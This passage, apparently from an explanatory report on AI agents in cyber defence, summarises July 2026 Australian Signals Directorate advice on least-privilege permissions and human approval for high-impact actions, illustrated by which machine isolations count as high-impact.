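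In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave similar advice specifically for cyber defence. It said organisations should start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses, give agents only the permissions they need, and keep human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. Isolating the payment server is clearly high-impact, but isolating one laptop probably isn't, unless it belongs to the engineer handling the incident.
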